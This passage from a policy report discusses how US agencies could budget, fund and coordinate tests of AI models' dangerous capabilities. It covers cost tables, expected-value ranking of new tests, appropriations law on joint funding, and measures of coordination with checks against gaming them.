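A saturated test can still be useful for testing weaker models. If the best models have been able to carry out an attack for a year, officials may want to know when a small open-weight model that runs on a home computer can do it too. The test's owner could keep 50 of the old tasks to check for this.

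### Dividing $10 million

Suppose the agencies have $10 million for the year, as much as the Commerce centre's whole annual budget. They could spend it like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shared harness, secure computers and results store | $2.5 million |
| Five runs of existing tests | $2 million |
| New test for help with biological weapons | $2 million |
| New test for wrong advice to benefit claimants | $0.5 million |
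| Two independent repeats | $0.8 million |
| Replacement of saturated or leaked test sets | $1.7 million |
| Reserve for surprises | $0.5 million |

The shared tools come first because every test uses them, and four separate sets would use up the entire budget.

The new tests fill the most serious gaps. One way to rank gaps is to multiply the chance that a danger is present by the chance that the test detects it and by the harm that officials could then prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could help cause a biological attack that does $10 billion of harm, and the test would detect this ability 80% of the time. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $80 million, which is $40 for each dollar spent. If there is a 30% chance of bad advice that does $20 million of harm, the benefits test, with the same detection rate, has an expected benefit of $4.8 million, or $9.60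 per dollar.

On these figures, both tests are worth paying for, but their ranking depends on a guess about a rare event. If the chance of the biological danger were 0.1%, that test would return only $4 per dollar and would rank below the benefits test. Each agency is also likely to think the risk it handles is the most serious. The estimators should therefore include people from outside the agencies that would receive the money, and they should publish their estimates as a range where secrecy allows.

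The two repeats should cover network intrusion and either chemical or biological weapons, and they should use different methods from the first tests. Each costs $400,000, the same as each run in the earlier inventory.

A $2 million test set that lasts 14 months costs about $1.7 million a year to replace (2 × 12/14), so this portfolio can keep only one such set up to date. Five would cost $8.6 million a year. On a budget this small, agencies should probably maintain a few excellent held-out sets and use cheaper or public ones for everything else.

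The portfolio's budget also leaves little money for administration. The FGDC spent $3.8 million on its own work in 2015, not counting other agencies' contributions. That was small compared with the billions the government spends on geospatial data, but it would be more than a third of this budget. A one-page record for each test and a short quarterly meeting would be more suitable than a list of 13 duties.

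### Who can pay

Congress could give all the money to one agency in a single appropriation. This suits shared tools and replacement sets, which every agency needs but none wants to buy alone. That agency can plan ahead, but Congress can easily cut a single line in one department's budget, and the other agencies may have little influence over the spending.

Alternatively, every agency could contribute, and it might be fair to divide half the cost equally and the other half by use. If the shared tools cost $2.5 million, four agencies would each pay $312,500 plus a share of the remaining $1.25 million. An agency with 60% of the use would pay about $1.06 million in total, and one with 5% would pay $375,000. If the agencies agreed on the quality and the shares in advance, it would help them avoid the kind of funding disputes that troubled the NPOESS satellite program.

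American law makes joint funding difficult. A permanent statute (31 U.S.C. § 1346) lets an agency spend its own money on an interagency group it belongs to. But for decades, Congress's annual spending laws have barred agencies from jointly financing a committee, council or similar group unless a law specifically approves it. Each member of the TRAINS Taskforce can pay its own staff to take part, but the members probably can't pool money for a TRAINS budget. A single agency can generally fund all of the group's work if it has a strong enough interest in that work.

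Congress could also make an exception, as it has for projects of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal research. A similar exception in a spending law would let the TRAINS agencies jointly fund shared test sets.

Agencies can already buy services from one another under the Economy Act (31 U.S.C. § 1535). The buyer needs available funds and has to decide that the purchase is in the government's best interest and that a private company couldn't do the work as cheaply or conveniently. The buyer pays the actual cost. For example, a benefits office could pay the Commerce centre to run a test on the office's claims. This would be a purchase from a department, so the ban on jointly financing committees should not apply.

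Building a test is harder to fund this way. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build and $400,000 each time it is run. A single buyer would pay $2.4 million. With five buyers the cost falls to $800,000 each, but every agency would prefer another to go first, as with the sponsors of cloud security reviews. The testing agency also can't charge more than its costs to save up for a replacement test.

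Timing is another problem because many agencies must commit some of their money by 30 September. If an agency orders a test in September and the developer delays the model until October, the ordering agency may lose whatever money the testing agency has not yet committed. An order should therefore name a second model that the testers can start on if the first is late.

The best arrangement is probably for Congress to fund the tools, the new tests and their replacements, while agencies pay for extra runs that only they need. If an agency has no money for an urgent run, the owner could pay for it from the reserve.

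### Measuring whether coordination works

The number of tests is easy to count but can be a misleading measure of duplication. Suppose agencies run 12 tests covering eight of the ten risks on their list, and a year later they run seven tests covering five risks. An official could present this as a 42% cut in duplication, although three risks no longer have a test. Dropping only the four duplicate tests would have kept all eight risks covered.

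A better measure would be the share of listed risks with a current test, which fell from 80% to 50%. But managers could raise that figure by taking difficult risks off the list, so it needs a check, as every measure does.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | It falls when an agency drops the only test for a risk | Count the risks that have a current test |
| Share of risks covered | It rises when managers shorten the list | Have outside experts review the list every year |
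| Results that agencies accept from one another | It rises when agencies accept weak tests | Repeat a random sample |
| Money saved | It depends on a guess about what agencies would have spent | Compare total spending and coverage with the year before |
| Days from access to result | It falls when testers try less hard | Rerun a few tests with more time |
| Agreement between agencies | It rises when they use the same faulty test | Compare tests that use different methods |
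| Dangerous abilities found | A low number could mean safe models or poor tests | Run the tests on an older model with a known ability |

Reports on procedure can also hide problems, such as the Interior bureaus' unknown spending. The members of an AI portfolio should publish its total spending, combining secret items if necessary, before they report how many forms they have completed.

The hardest thing to measure is whether a test improved a decision. About a month after each result, the owner could ask each user what they did with it and what they would have done without it. If nobody can name a decision that the test affected after several results, the owner should usually drop it, even if it is up to date, unless it is meant to detect a rare catastrophe.
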